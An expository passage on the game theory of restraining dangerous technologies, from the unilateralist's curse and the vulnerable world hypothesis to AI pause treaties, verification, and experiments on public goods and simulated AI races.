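Suppose that twenty countries can each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen judge that the costs would outweigh the benefits. The twentieth disagrees and goes ahead, and the temperature falls for everyone. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this example to show how a group can go wrong even if all its members want only the common good. The countries differ in their estimates of the net benefit, and the one with the highest estimate decides for all of them. The highest estimate in a large group is usually too high, which is also why the winner of an auction often overpays.

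In one model, each actor's estimate of an action's value is the true value plus an independent random error. Let p be the probability that an actor thinks a harmful action is beneficial. The probability that at least one of N actors makes this mistake is 1 − (1 − p)^N. If p is 5 per cent, the chance that someone takes the harmful action is 40 per cent with ten actors and 92 per cent with fifty. To reduce the risk for fifty actors to 5 per cent, each would have to be wrong only about once in a thousand times.

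An agreement that covers 45 of the fifty actors still leaves five free to act, with a 23 per cent chance of release. That is a large improvement, but the figure holds only if the five holdouts are no more optimistic than the rest, and those who refuse to sign probably are more optimistic. If each of them has a 30 per cent chance of misjudging the release, the risk is 83 per cent.

The formula overstates the danger when errors are not independent. Fifty actors who rely on the same flawed study will tend to be wrong together. If their errors were perfectly correlated, the risk would stay at 5 per cent however many actors there were, and real groups fall somewhere between that case and full independence.

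Trust solves the assurance game but does not help here. An actor that fully trusts the others to hold back will still go ahead if it believes the action is good. It needs to know why the others held back.

### Deferring to the group

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone make themselves less likely to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. The most obvious way to do this is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. This fails if the actors cannot identify one another, if they still disagree afterwards, or if the evidence is itself dangerous.

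An actor can also correct its own estimate without talking to anyone, by asking what the action would be worth if everybody else had judged it harmful. Bostrom and colleagues give an example in which true values and errors are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. A lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero, but the threshold rises to 0.54 for each of two actors and to 1 for each of four. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, makes the related point that whether agents suffer from the curse depends on how they reason. But an actor must know roughly how many others could act to make this correction, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that real people can usually carry it out.

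The remaining option is to leave the decision to a law, a vote or a single decision-maker. Actors may keep their own opinions as long as they do not act on them or, in the paper's words, "comply in action, defy in thought." Suppose there are five actors, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of error. If each acts on its own judgment, the risk of a harmful release is 23 per cent. The risk falls to 5 per cent if one actor, even one chosen arbitrarily, decides for all, and to about 0.1 per cent if they decide by majority vote.

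Voting also blocks good actions that few people recognise as good. If each of five actors has a 20 per cent chance of seeing that an action is worthwhile, at least one will take it 67 per cent of the time when they act independently, but a majority will approve it only 6 per cent of the time. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents on the Vietnam War, though most colleagues with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history may not support their principle, because mavericks started much of what people now regard as progress. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* builds on that concession.

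Deferring to the group might have blocked valuable acts such as Daniel Ellsberg's leak of the Pentagon Papers. "The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" responds that people may remember the successes of unilateral action better than the failures, and that a vote could include outsiders, who might have backed Ellsberg. It also suggests that past societies were so deferential that the curse may have pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. The paper gives examples of both successes and failures, the latter including a landowner's release of rabbits in Australia in 1859. It doesn't count them, so whether deference would have led to better results in the past remains open. The case for deference is strongest where a mistaken action would cause permanent harm, since a group that wrongly blocks a useful publication can usually reconsider later.

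The same arithmetic applies to agreements that need everyone's consent. If fifty governments must all ratify a good treaty, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful, the treaty fails 92 per cent of the time. Giving every member a veto errs towards caution when the decision is whether to release a dangerous technology, but it recreates the unilateralist's curse when the decision is whether to adopt a safeguard, because one mistaken member can block it.

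### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom drops the assumption that everyone means well. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball because they require several kilograms of material that is very hard to produce. Bostrom argues that if anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from common household materials, secrecy would have failed sooner or later and some people would have used the bombs.

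His hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or something as bad. The default condition has three parts:

- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
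- No reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, particularly where vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have a wide range of motives. Many act largely from self-interest, and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

He distinguishes four ways in which a technology could be a black ball.

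| Type | How the harm arises | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Nuclear bombs made from household materials | Policing that stops almost every attempt, in every country |
| 2a | A few powerful actors have strong incentives to cause or risk mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the attacker safe | Enforceable agreement between states |
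| 2b | Very many actors gain from small harms that add up | A much more severe form of global warming | Regulation within states and agreement between them |
| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated actors go ahead | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution before first use |

Types 1 and 2a need very different institutions. In Type 2a, ordinary leaders respond to bad incentives, so a treaty that changes the incentives of two or three governments may be enough. Bostrom gives the race to develop superintelligent machines as a possible real example of Type 2a. In Type 1, nearly everyone already refrains, but deterrence does not stop the few who would use the technology whatever the punishment. If one person in a million is like this, a world of eight billion contains 8,000 of them.

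Bostrom thinks that halving the number of people willing to cause mass destruction might cut the Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether a disaster would take thousands of such people or just one. Suppose the number required is equally likely to fall in any tenfold range, such as 1 to 10 or 10 to 100. Halving the number of willing people lowers it by about 0.3 of one such range. If the uncertainty spans three ranges, the risk falls by 10 per cent, and if it spans six, by 5 per cent.

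### The step to surveillance and world government

Bostrom settles on two remedies after ruling out others: policing good enough to catch almost every attempt, and global governance strong enough to bind states. He argues that stopping all invention is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe. Censorship does not prevent rediscovery, and controls on materials fail if the materials are everywhere. For the policing, he imagines everyone wearing a device that streams video and sound to computers, which alert the police to suspicious behaviour. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world output. Since such a system would take years to build and a black ball might give only days of warning, the capacity would have to exist in advance.

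Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question and gives several ways in which surveillance and world government could go badly. He claims only to have found one reason in their favour, whose strength depends on how probable the hypothesis is, and does not conclude that the world should build them. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a critical forum essay, first described the proposal as a cure-all, but its author partly withdrew that description after a reader objected.

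The essay's main objection still holds after the correction. States have caused the events that come closest to Bostrom's threshold. The Mongol conquests may have killed over 10 per cent of the world's population, and the Khmer Rouge killed nearly 20 per cent of Cambodia's. A global state with total surveillance would have to suppress everyone who resisted it, and no rival state could stop it. Bostrom answers that designers could require several independent bodies to approve any use of the system, and that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a crisis. He admits that he has not shown how likely such safeguards are to work, so nobody can say whether his remedy would lower the total risk.

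In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković adds that repression may create new members of the apocalyptic residual. His main illustration is a character in a novel, which is weak evidence. By Bostrom's own reasoning, halving the residual would lower the risk only slightly, and doubling it would raise the risk by about as little. The danger from a captured world state seems a much more serious objection.

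Critics also question whether black balls exist. As *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out, no statistical analysis can settle this until somebody draws one or the urn is empty. Bostrom relies on thought experiments and on evidence that experts make mistakes. In 1954, for example, American scientists predicted that a nuclear test would yield 6 megatons, and it yielded 15. This shows that competent people could miss a hidden danger, but not how many such dangers there are. The evidence is too weak to justify watching everyone on earth. It better supports the narrower measures that Bostrom suggests starting with, such as background checks in some laboratories and better tracking of key biological materials, because these would do far less harm if he is wrong.

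Ćirković would replace Bostrom's urn with a map of how technologies develop. He argues that researchers can trace the steps that lead to a technology, so they should identify dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. Such a map would face a problem that Bostrom describes in his nuclear example. A scientist who wants to persuade colleagues to avoid a discovery has to explain why it is dangerous, which spreads the knowledge.

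### Building the defence first

Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Bostrom supports this approach and notes that it makes sense even if people will eventually invent everything they can, because the order of invention matters. For example, better outbreak monitoring is more useful before an engineered pandemic than after one. He does not think the approach solves cases in which destruction has a lasting advantage over defence.

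*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* relies more on defence and less on governments' ability to choose. It argues that most dangers have several possible antidotes (for a pandemic, vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems) and that faster progress shortens the wait for them. If an antidote arrives ten years after the danger and each year of exposure carries a 5 per cent chance of disaster, the total risk is 40 per cent. Doubling the speed of all progress cuts it to 23 per cent. But if five of the ten years are spent on manufacturing and distribution, which do not speed up, the risk falls only to 32 per cent. The argument also depends on an antidote existing.

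The essay's criticism of regulators is stronger. A ban on a cheaper way to enrich uranium would stop power companies, which obey the law, more reliably than it would stop a government seeking weapons. Paying for defensive research avoids this problem because it doesn't need the cooperation of the people most likely to refuse.

### Synthetic biology and open AI models

Synthetic biology fits these models better than it fits a two-player race because an infectious agent can spread by itself. Bostrom compares two technologies that would each take five semi-skilled people a year to use. Most cities would probably survive if the result were one small nuclear device, but if it were an agent that can kill billions from a single release, one successful team anywhere would be enough to cause that harm. This could happen without any competition, and a treaty between the two leading powers would not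 restrain other capable groups.

The single-actor model fits biological weapons imperfectly. The biological agent in Bostrom's comparison is hypothetical, and a new method may at first be usable only by specialists in a few laboratories. N is small during that period, so screening staff can meaningfully reduce the risk. Bostrom suggests having a few monitored companies make DNA to order, which would keep N small for longer. State weapons programmes are closer to Type 2a, because governments have interests that a treaty can address.

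Developers of open-weight AI models publish the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. This raises the single-actor problem in two ways. The decision to publish is subject to the unilateralist's curse, and publication creates a Type 1 vulnerability if the model makes mass harm easy. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) notes that nobody can withdraw all the copies of a published model or ensure that they receive safety updates. Users can also remove the safeguards, as *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) points out, and developers cannot monitor for misuse as they can with a model they host.

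The harm from a release depends on what is already available. The *International AI Safety Report* describes broad agreement that evaluators should judge openness by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing alternatives. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), OpenAI found in August 2025 that its open model scored only 1.2 percentage points below its best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, and that leading Chinese open models performed comparably. Once one such model is public, each later release of similar capability adds little risk. The unilateralist's curse therefore applies mainly to the first release at each new level of capability, and a rule based only on marginal risk will restrain nobody after that.

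Open release also differs from the model in which actors mean well. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that developers may publish weights for strategic reasons as well as out of a commitment to open science. Learning that others think publication unwise will not stop a company that hopes to gain from it, but a penalty might. Few organisations can train the most capable models, so N is smaller than in biology. Their errors are probably correlated because they run similar tests. Withholding a model can also be a mistake, since outside researchers use open models to find flaws and improve safety.

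A government can remove the unilateralist's curse among developers on its territory by forbidding them to publish a dangerous model. Bostrom and colleagues warn that relying on national laws recreates the curse among countries, because the country with the most favourable view of an action is the most likely to allow it. Once a developer there publishes the model's weights, people in every other country can download them, so the ban has to cover every country where someone can build such a model.

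## Theory of agreements that rivals can keep and check

A ban that covers every such country requires a treaty, which has to be self-enforcing because no higher authority can make states comply. Countries can undermine it by staying out and benefiting from the others' restraint, which is the bigger worry when many countries matter. With only two rivals, the bigger worry is that one will sign and then cheat in secret.

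### Why most countries stay out

Suppose ten countries must each decide whether to restrain a dangerous technology. A country that restrains it loses 10 units of benefit but makes all ten countries safer, which is worth 4 units to each, itself included. A country that did this alone would lose 10 and gain 4, so without a treaty no country restrains the technology and each gets 0. If all ten restrained it, each would get 4 × 10 − 10 = 30.

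Suppose each of ten countries can take an action that loses it 10 but gives every country, itself included, 4. If three sign a treaty to act, each gets 4 × 3 − 10, or 2, while the seven outsiders do nothing and get 12. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, explained why such a treaty neither shrinks nor grows. If one member left, the other two would each get −2 if they continued, so they would stop too, and the leaver would get 0 instead of 2. An outsider that joined would get 6 instead of 12. The ten countries together therefore get 90, compared with 300 if they all acted.

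In Barrett's model, the number of members is the smallest whole number above the ratio of the cost of restraint to its benefit. Here the ratio is 10/4, so three countries join. Raising the cost to 37 raises the ratio to 9.25, and all ten countries join because the treaty would collapse if one left. But full cooperation is then worth only 3 to each country. Barrett concluded that a self-enforcing treaty can bind all of the world's 200 or so countries only when they have little to gain from it.

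Repeated dealings change this only slightly. In the two-company game described earlier, patient players deterred cheating by threatening never to cooperate again. Barrett objected that countries can renegotiate. Suppose one of the ten countries cheats for a round, then makes amends by restraining itself alone for a round. The other nine get 4 each if they punish it by not restraining themselves in that round, but 30 each if they forgive it at once. They will forgive it, and a country that expects forgiveness will cheat. In a group of three, the other two get 4 each from punishing and only 2 each from forgiving, so their threat to punish is believable.

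This limit does not apply to two patient countries that both gain from joint restraint, which is encouraging for AI if only the United States and China can build the most dangerous systems. Barrett argued that a treaty that deters countries from leaving also deters cheating without further penalties, since the worst a cheat can do is behave like a non-member. This holds only if the other parties can see what the cheat is doing.

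### Terms that bring more countries in

A treaty can penalise outsiders through trade restrictions. Suppose each member's restrictions lower every outsider's payoff by 1.4. When the treaty has four members, a fifth country would stay out, because it gets 10 by joining and 10.4 by not joining. Once there are five members, a sixth gets 14 by joining and 13 by staying out, and every remaining country also does better by joining. If all the countries had joined, a country that left would get 23.4 instead of 30.

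Joining is now an assurance game, as Barrett pointed out in a later article. Three members and ten members are both stable, and the outcome depends on how many countries expect the others to join. *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) likewise describes linking trade to a public good as a coordination game at best. The example also leaves out what the restrictions cost the members themselves. If that cost is high, outsiders may doubt that the members will carry them out. The ozone treaty relied partly on such a threat. For AI, the obvious counterpart would be to deny outsiders advanced chips.

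A minimum-participation clause, under which a treaty binds nobody until a set number of countries have ratified it, deters free riding only if countries would stick to that number. If the clause requires all ten countries, one that refuses gets 0 instead of 30. But the other nine could then drop the clause and go ahead alone, which would give them 26 each and the holdout 36. A country that expects this will hold out. In this example, three is the only threshold the members would stick to. Barrett noted that most treaties end up with more parties than their clause requires, and inferred that the clause usually helps countries coordinate rather than deterring free riders.

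Technical standards can reduce the burden of restraint as more countries adopt them. If sharing a secure chip design saves each member 1.4 for every other member, a country gains by joining once five others have, the same threshold as under the trade penalty. Members don't have to punish anyone, so the agreement doesn't depend on a credible threat. But it works only if the standard actually saves members something, and a rule that only slows development does not.

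### Inspections that reveal too much

Inspection seems the natural remedy for secret cheating. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why rivals seldom agree to arms control when a deal would spare both the cost of arming. In their model, one state can arm in secret, and the other can reward it for not doing so.

Suppose a state gives up 2 units of value to try to arm, and has a 10 per cent chance of success. Success is worth 60 more than being caught, so the expected gain from trying is 0.1 × 60 − 2, or 4. The reward for compliance is worth 20. The state loses it if the attempt succeeds, because the new weapons are then visible, or if the attempt fails and the other side detects it. If spies have a 5 per cent chance of detecting a failed attempt, the expected loss is (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) × 20, or 2.9. This is less than the gain of 4, so the state cheats. If inspections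 raise the chance of detection to 40 per cent, the expected loss rises to 9.2 and the state complies.

But a visit to a military base to check whether a state is arming may also show inspectors how best to attack the base. Suppose the inspecting state gets 50 from the deal and could get 45 from an attack. It keeps the deal, but if what it learns from inspections raises the value of an attack to 55, it does better by attacking. A workable deal needs inspections intrusive enough to catch a cheat but limited enough to keep the inspected state safe, and sometimes no level of inspection does both.

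Coe and Vaynman found this trade-off in Iraq after the Gulf War, in arms control between the world wars, and in the superpowers' Cold War negotiations. Iraq obstructed inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, even though, on their account, it had nothing to hide. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have revealed its military weaknesses. The most successful agreement of that period limited only large warships, which spies could count without inspections. Together these rivalries account for almost 40 per cent of all the arming of the past two centuries, but three chosen settings cannot show how often the trade-off, rather than some other obstacle, prevented a deal.

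This problem is probably severe for AI. An inspector who checks what a data centre is training may learn how the model works and how to copy it. A rival could also use a list of declared data centres to choose targets, which matters if, as *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes, rivals deter one another by threatening to sabotage AI projects.

### Technology in return for restraint

A country that leads a race cannot buy its rival out of it with either a lump sum or instalments. The rival could take a lump sum and keep racing. With instalments, the leader keeps advancing while it pays, and once the rival can no longer catch up, the leader has no reason to keep paying. The rival foresees this and refuses the deal at the start.

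*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a draft marked as preliminary, models a bargain that avoids both problems. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear technology while they forgo nuclear weapons. In the model, the laggard gives up one line of research, and the leader shares other discoveries with it. The laggard keeps learning, so it can resume the race if the leader stops sharing. This gives the leader a lasting reason to keep sharing. The laggard also avoids repeating the leader's mistakes. Such bargains can work even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

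Whether agreements between rivals work depends on how far apart the rivals are. When ordinary advances bring small benefits, a leader can persuade a distant laggard not to compete. When ordinary advances are valuable and the stakes of finishing first are high, the laggard must be close enough to compel the leader to make a deal. In some cases, an agreement works only if the gap is neither too small nor too large.

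Stafford and Trager leave open how governments would measure the research they exchange. Governments would also have to find technology that is worth having but does not help with the forbidden work. Stafford and Trager acknowledge the worry that civilian nuclear assistance has encouraged the spread of weapons technology. Separating safe technology from dangerous technology is probably harder for general-purpose AI, where an advance that improves a commercial product may also speed up dangerous research.

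### Why time runs out on a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, November 2026) combines the temptation to cheat and the cost of catching cheats in one model. A leader and a follower agree to pause AI development while continuing safety research. The follower is six months behind, and at first about 81 per cent of its progress comes from copying the leader's discoveries. If it secretly raced while the leader paused, it would need 12 months to catch up, because it would have less and less to copy as the gap closed.

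Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1 if both race. If one country breaks out by advancing in secret and its rival does not respond, the first gets 3.2 and the rival gets 0.6. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma. If monitors catch the breakout in time, the rival restarts its own programme and both get 1. If the probability of catching it in time is q, a breakout yields 3.2 − 2.2q on average, which is no better than the 2.5 from both pausing once q reaches about 0.32.

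If monitoring would produce an average of m findings per month during a breakout, the chance of catching the breakout within w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that chance to be at least 0.32, m must be at least 0.383/w. With 12 months to catch the follower, the minimum is 0.032 findings per month, or one every 31 months on average. Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27m, or 0.86 at that rate. Each gains 1.5 from pausing instead of racing, so both are willing to accept monitoring.

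The cost rises because both countries' computing power keeps doubling every six months during the pause. A follower that breaks out of the pause later starts with more chips and catches up faster, which leaves the monitors less time.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring cost to each country | Gain left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 0.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 0.30 |
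| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 0.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | −0.30 |

The cost reaches 1.5 at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls to 6.89 months. Monitoring could still deter a breakout after that, but neither country would pay for it voluntarily. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, voluntary cooperation ends earlier, at month 10.9. Doubling the cost of monitoring prevents the pause from starting at all. Halving it keeps cooperation possible through month 31.8. The model stops applying then, though cooperation has not broken down, because Gan assumes a 36-month pause and the scheduled restart would come before a follower could catch up.

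This level of monitoring makes a breakout unattractive, but a country that tried one anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that chance to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take about six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2, more than three times what it gains from pausing. If one successful breakout could do irreversible harm, this kind of deterrence seems to offer little protection.

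Rivals with similar resources have even less time. A follower six months behind but with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and at the baseline cost no pause could begin. This is in tension with Stafford and Trager's bargain, in which the leader keeps its word because the laggard is close behind. A leader that shares capability research to win a rival's restraint also shortens its own warning time. Safety research does not have this drawback in Gan's model. An agreement that commits both countries to the same safety research makes a pause safer and therefore more valuable, and cooperation lasts through month 25.5.

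The dates depend on judgments about a scenario. Gan took the follower's lag and catch-up time from the AI Futures Project, and chose the national payoffs and the monitoring cost for illustration. These payoffs assume milder risks than the scenario does. With the scenario's figure, a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, the leader at first prefers to wait rather than respond to a breakout, so its threat to restart is not a deterrent. Cooperation is then possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent, cooperation is possible only very briefly.

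Gan also assumes that overtaking a paused leader is valuable in itself. In the scenario, a follower that broke out at the start would overtake the leader, but after the 36-month pause ended, the leader would still be first to reach AI that surpasses top human experts. The follower would gain only if it could use its temporary lead.

Cooperation has a time limit because a growing stock of chips shortens any secret race. The predicted dates are less dependable than this mechanism. If computing power doubles every three months instead of six, for example, cooperation ends at month 10.9. By the same logic, a treaty that also froze the stock of chips would remove the time limit.

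Gan counts the resources that monitoring consumes but not the harm that inspection can do to a country's security, which Coe and Vaynman identified. The baseline example assumes that a unit of monitoring costs each country 27, and a pause can begin only if that cost is below about 47. If inspection also harmed each country in proportion to the amount of monitoring, and that harm equaled three quarters of the monitoring cost, the two countries would never begin a pause.

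### What inspectors would check

The AI Futures Project has proposed an agreement of this kind, called Plan A. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. During the pause, each country would declare its computing power, and inspectors would count chips and audit data centres. Developers would train models only in audited clusters and make their research transparent. The pause would last 60 months, more than three times as long as cooperation lasts in Gan's main example. It would therefore need much cheaper monitoring, slower growth in computing power or a larger gain from cooperating.

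Chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to inspect than the models that run on them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, such as the neutron readings they used to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical. No comparable instrument can detect in advance that an AI system will do harm. Methods for examining a model's internal workings do not yet produce evidence that experts generally accept. Fujimoto and Benz write about military AI, but any treaty that limits what models can do would have the same problem.

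Chip counts and audits do not require inspectors to judge the model itself, but nobody has shown how quickly they would expose a hidden programme, or at what cost. Gan treats their technical effectiveness as an open question and assumes that every finding is true, although a false alarm could end a pause that both sides were honouring.

Scher and colleagues propose a cap on the computing power used to train a model. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that better data and algorithms would still improve models under such a cap. The cap would therefore slow progress without stopping it, and the same improvements would help a country that cheats do more with a small, hidden stock of chips. Finke also describes proposals for countries to hold keys to one another's AI infrastructure, so that any of them could halt development by withholding its key. Countries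 could then respond to cheating almost immediately, but each government would have to let a rival switch off its data centres. Finke assumes no such system exists, which leaves damage to a country's reputation as the main reason to comply.

An agreement also needs terms for ending or loosening it. None of the earlier arms and environmental treaties Finke examined set out the conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. He recommends a fixed period of restraint, during which a new organisation would work out when development could safely resume. Countries could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about that long, so the signatories would have time to react if an outsider started building one.

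A fixed end date is easy to verify, but developers who expect the limit to lapse can spend the last months preparing to race. Tying the end of the limit to progress in safety research would avoid that, but governments would have to agree on how much progress is enough, and companies with money at stake would push to satisfy the condition's wording rather than its purpose. A council of experts could decide, but Finke expects governments to see this as a loss of sovereignty and to be less willing to sign.

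## Experiments with people, and simulated races

Formal models of treaties assume that governments compare payoffs and pick the larger one. Experimenters can test that assumption by paying people to play the games in these models. Their results show which pressures people respond to, at least when the sums are small and the players are mostly students.

### Paying to punish

Economists usually study free riding with a public-goods game. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (2002), Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter gave each of four players 20 tokens to keep or to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each player, so contributing one returned 1.6 tokens to the group but left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. Each player ended with 32 tokens if all four gave everything, and with 20 if nobody gave anything. A player who gave nothing while the other three gave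 everything ended with 44.

Fehr and Gächter had 240 students play in groups that were reshuffled every round, so that nobody could build a reputation. In rounds without punishment, contributions fell over time. In other rounds, players saw what the others had given and could pay 1 token to take 3 away from somebody. A selfish player would never punish, since she pays and only the target's future partners benefit. Many students punished anyway, mostly targeting people who had given little, and contributions rose.

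In the repeated two-company game described earlier, a company could punish a reckless rival only by becoming reckless itself. Players in the punishment rounds could punish a free rider while continuing to contribute. A free rider among three full contributors gains 12 tokens, and the others need to spend just over 4 tokens between them to wipe out that gain. In *Implications for climate-change policy of research on cooperation in social dilemmas*, a 2008 World Bank background paper, Irwin recommended that climate policy also let cooperators punish defectors without withdrawing their own cooperation. Fines and trade restrictions allow this, but a threat to resume racing does not. Irwin also called for more, and more timely, public information about who is cooperating.

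Players can also misuse the power to punish. Benedikt Herrmann, Christian Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities for *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (2008). In cities such as Boston and Copenhagen, players mainly punished those who gave less than they did. In cities such as Athens and Muscat, they also often punished those who gave as much as they did or more, and contributions stayed low. Such punishment was more common where norms of civic cooperation and the rule of law were weak.

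A comparison of 16 cities cannot show that weak law causes spiteful punishment. If it does, punishment is an unpromising way to sustain cooperation between states, because they have no common legal authority. Either way, the result counts against letting competitors penalise one another directly, since a company could use that power against a careful rival. It seems safer to give the power to a regulator with no stake in the race.

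### Avoiding a shared disaster

In a public-goods game, each token adds a little to what everyone gets, but a catastrophe may have a threshold, so that a group must contribute enough or lose nearly everything. *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues, 2008) describes an experiment in which 180 students, each given €40, played in 30 groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a student could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a climate fund. If the group reached €120, everyone kept their remaining money. If the group fell short, they lost that money with a probability of 90, 50 or 10 per cent, depending on the treatment.

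| Risk of loss if the group falls short | Each keeps if all pay an equal share | Each keeps on average if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

The middle columns suggest that the bottom row does not show a failure of cooperation. At a 10 per cent risk, the students did better by accepting the risk than by paying, so they had no collective action problem. At 50 per cent, the two options were worth the same. Only at 90 per cent did the group clearly gain from paying, and half of the groups still missed the target, most of them narrowly. In the last round, a student with €20 left could expect to keep only €2 if the group fell short, while paying another €4 to close the gap would have left €16. These groups lost their money even though the danger was obvious, they knew the target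 and paying was clearly worthwhile.

Anna Dreber, who co-wrote a commentary on the experiment, told IPS, a news agency, that groups which failed could learn to do better by playing again. That is encouraging for fisheries and minor industrial accidents, but it offers little help with a disaster that leaves no chance to try again.

*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* used much the same game with groups of 3, 7 and 11, and let some groups communicate in a minimal way about how they felt and what they expected. Communication helped those groups keep investing even when they had fallen well behind, although larger groups still succeeded less often. A group that missed its target had a 50 per cent chance of losing its remaining money, so at the outset paying an equal share left a player no better off on average than paying nothing. Once everyone had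 paid half of their share, however, finishing would leave each player with 20 units, while stopping would leave only 15 on average. At that point, a player who heard that the others meant to continue had good reason to do the same.

People were much less willing to pay for a benefit that others would enjoy. Max Planck Society's *People don't put a high value on climate protection* describes a variant in which groups that gave away more than half their money earned an extra €45 per person. In one treatment, the researchers would have spent the reward on planting trees, which would mostly benefit other people, decades later. Every group in that treatment missed the target. The sample was small, but the result fits the earlier warning that cooperation among developers need not protect anyone else.

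### When nobody knows where the threshold is

Milinski's students knew exactly how much their group had to contribute. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (2012), Barrett and Dannenberg tested what happens when the threshold or the loss is uncertain. They put 400 students into groups of ten, who could make proposals and non-binding pledges before contributing. In the simplest treatment, the group had to contribute 150 units to avoid a loss of €15 per member. In the second, the loss could be anywhere from €10 to €20. In the third, the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 units. The fourth combined both uncertainties.

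Groups generally avoided the disaster when they knew the threshold, whether or not they knew the size of the loss. When they did not know the threshold, cooperation collapsed. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, a review of this and later experiments, reports that an uncertain threshold makes catastrophe "all but guaranteed". Players still gave more than in games with no threshold.

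A simplified version of the payoffs shows why uncertainty about the threshold matters much more than uncertainty about the size of the loss. Suppose a unit of restraint costs the player who provides it €1. If the group knows it needs 150 units and has 149, the last unit saves its provider €15, so somebody will pay for it. This remains true if the loss might be €10 or €20. But if the threshold could be anywhere in a range of 100 units, one more unit within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only 1 percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to its provider and €1.50 to the group of ten. The group would gain from the unit but the player providing it would lose money, so uncertainty about the threshold has turned an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma.

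With these numbers, the change comes when the range is 15 units wide. In a narrower range, each unit is worth more than €1 to its provider. The economists Barrett and Dannenberg derived a dividing line of this kind in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* and tested it in the laboratory. Behaviour changed sharply around the line, with cooperation succeeding where uncertainty was small and failing where it was large.

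AI developers are probably on the wrong side of any such line, since forecasters disagree even about whether the risk is large. Better science might not help for a long time. In the example, research that halved the range from 100 units to 50 would raise the value of a unit to its provider from 15 cents to 30, and still nobody would pay. People would start to pay only once the range fell below 15. Meanwhile, a government could set an artificial threshold, such as a limit on training runs with a heavy penalty for crossing it. Companies would then know exactly where their losses began, even if the point of real danger remained unknown. None of these experiments tested an artificial threshold, and if the limit applied between states, somebody would first have to agree to impose the penalty.

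### People in an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han had pairs of players compete in a race, which, unlike a climate game, a player could win by finishing ahead of the other. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that connects researchers with paid volunteers, and 340 completed the experiment. The average age was about 28, and 44 per cent were South African. Each earned £2 for roughly 20 minutes, plus a bonus of up to £5.

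Two players each acted for a company. In every round, each chose Safe, which moved their company forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moved it 1.5 steps. Unsafe also earned more points immediately: 2.4 instead of 1 against a rival who chose Safe, and 2 instead of 0.6 against a rival who chose Unsafe. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split them.

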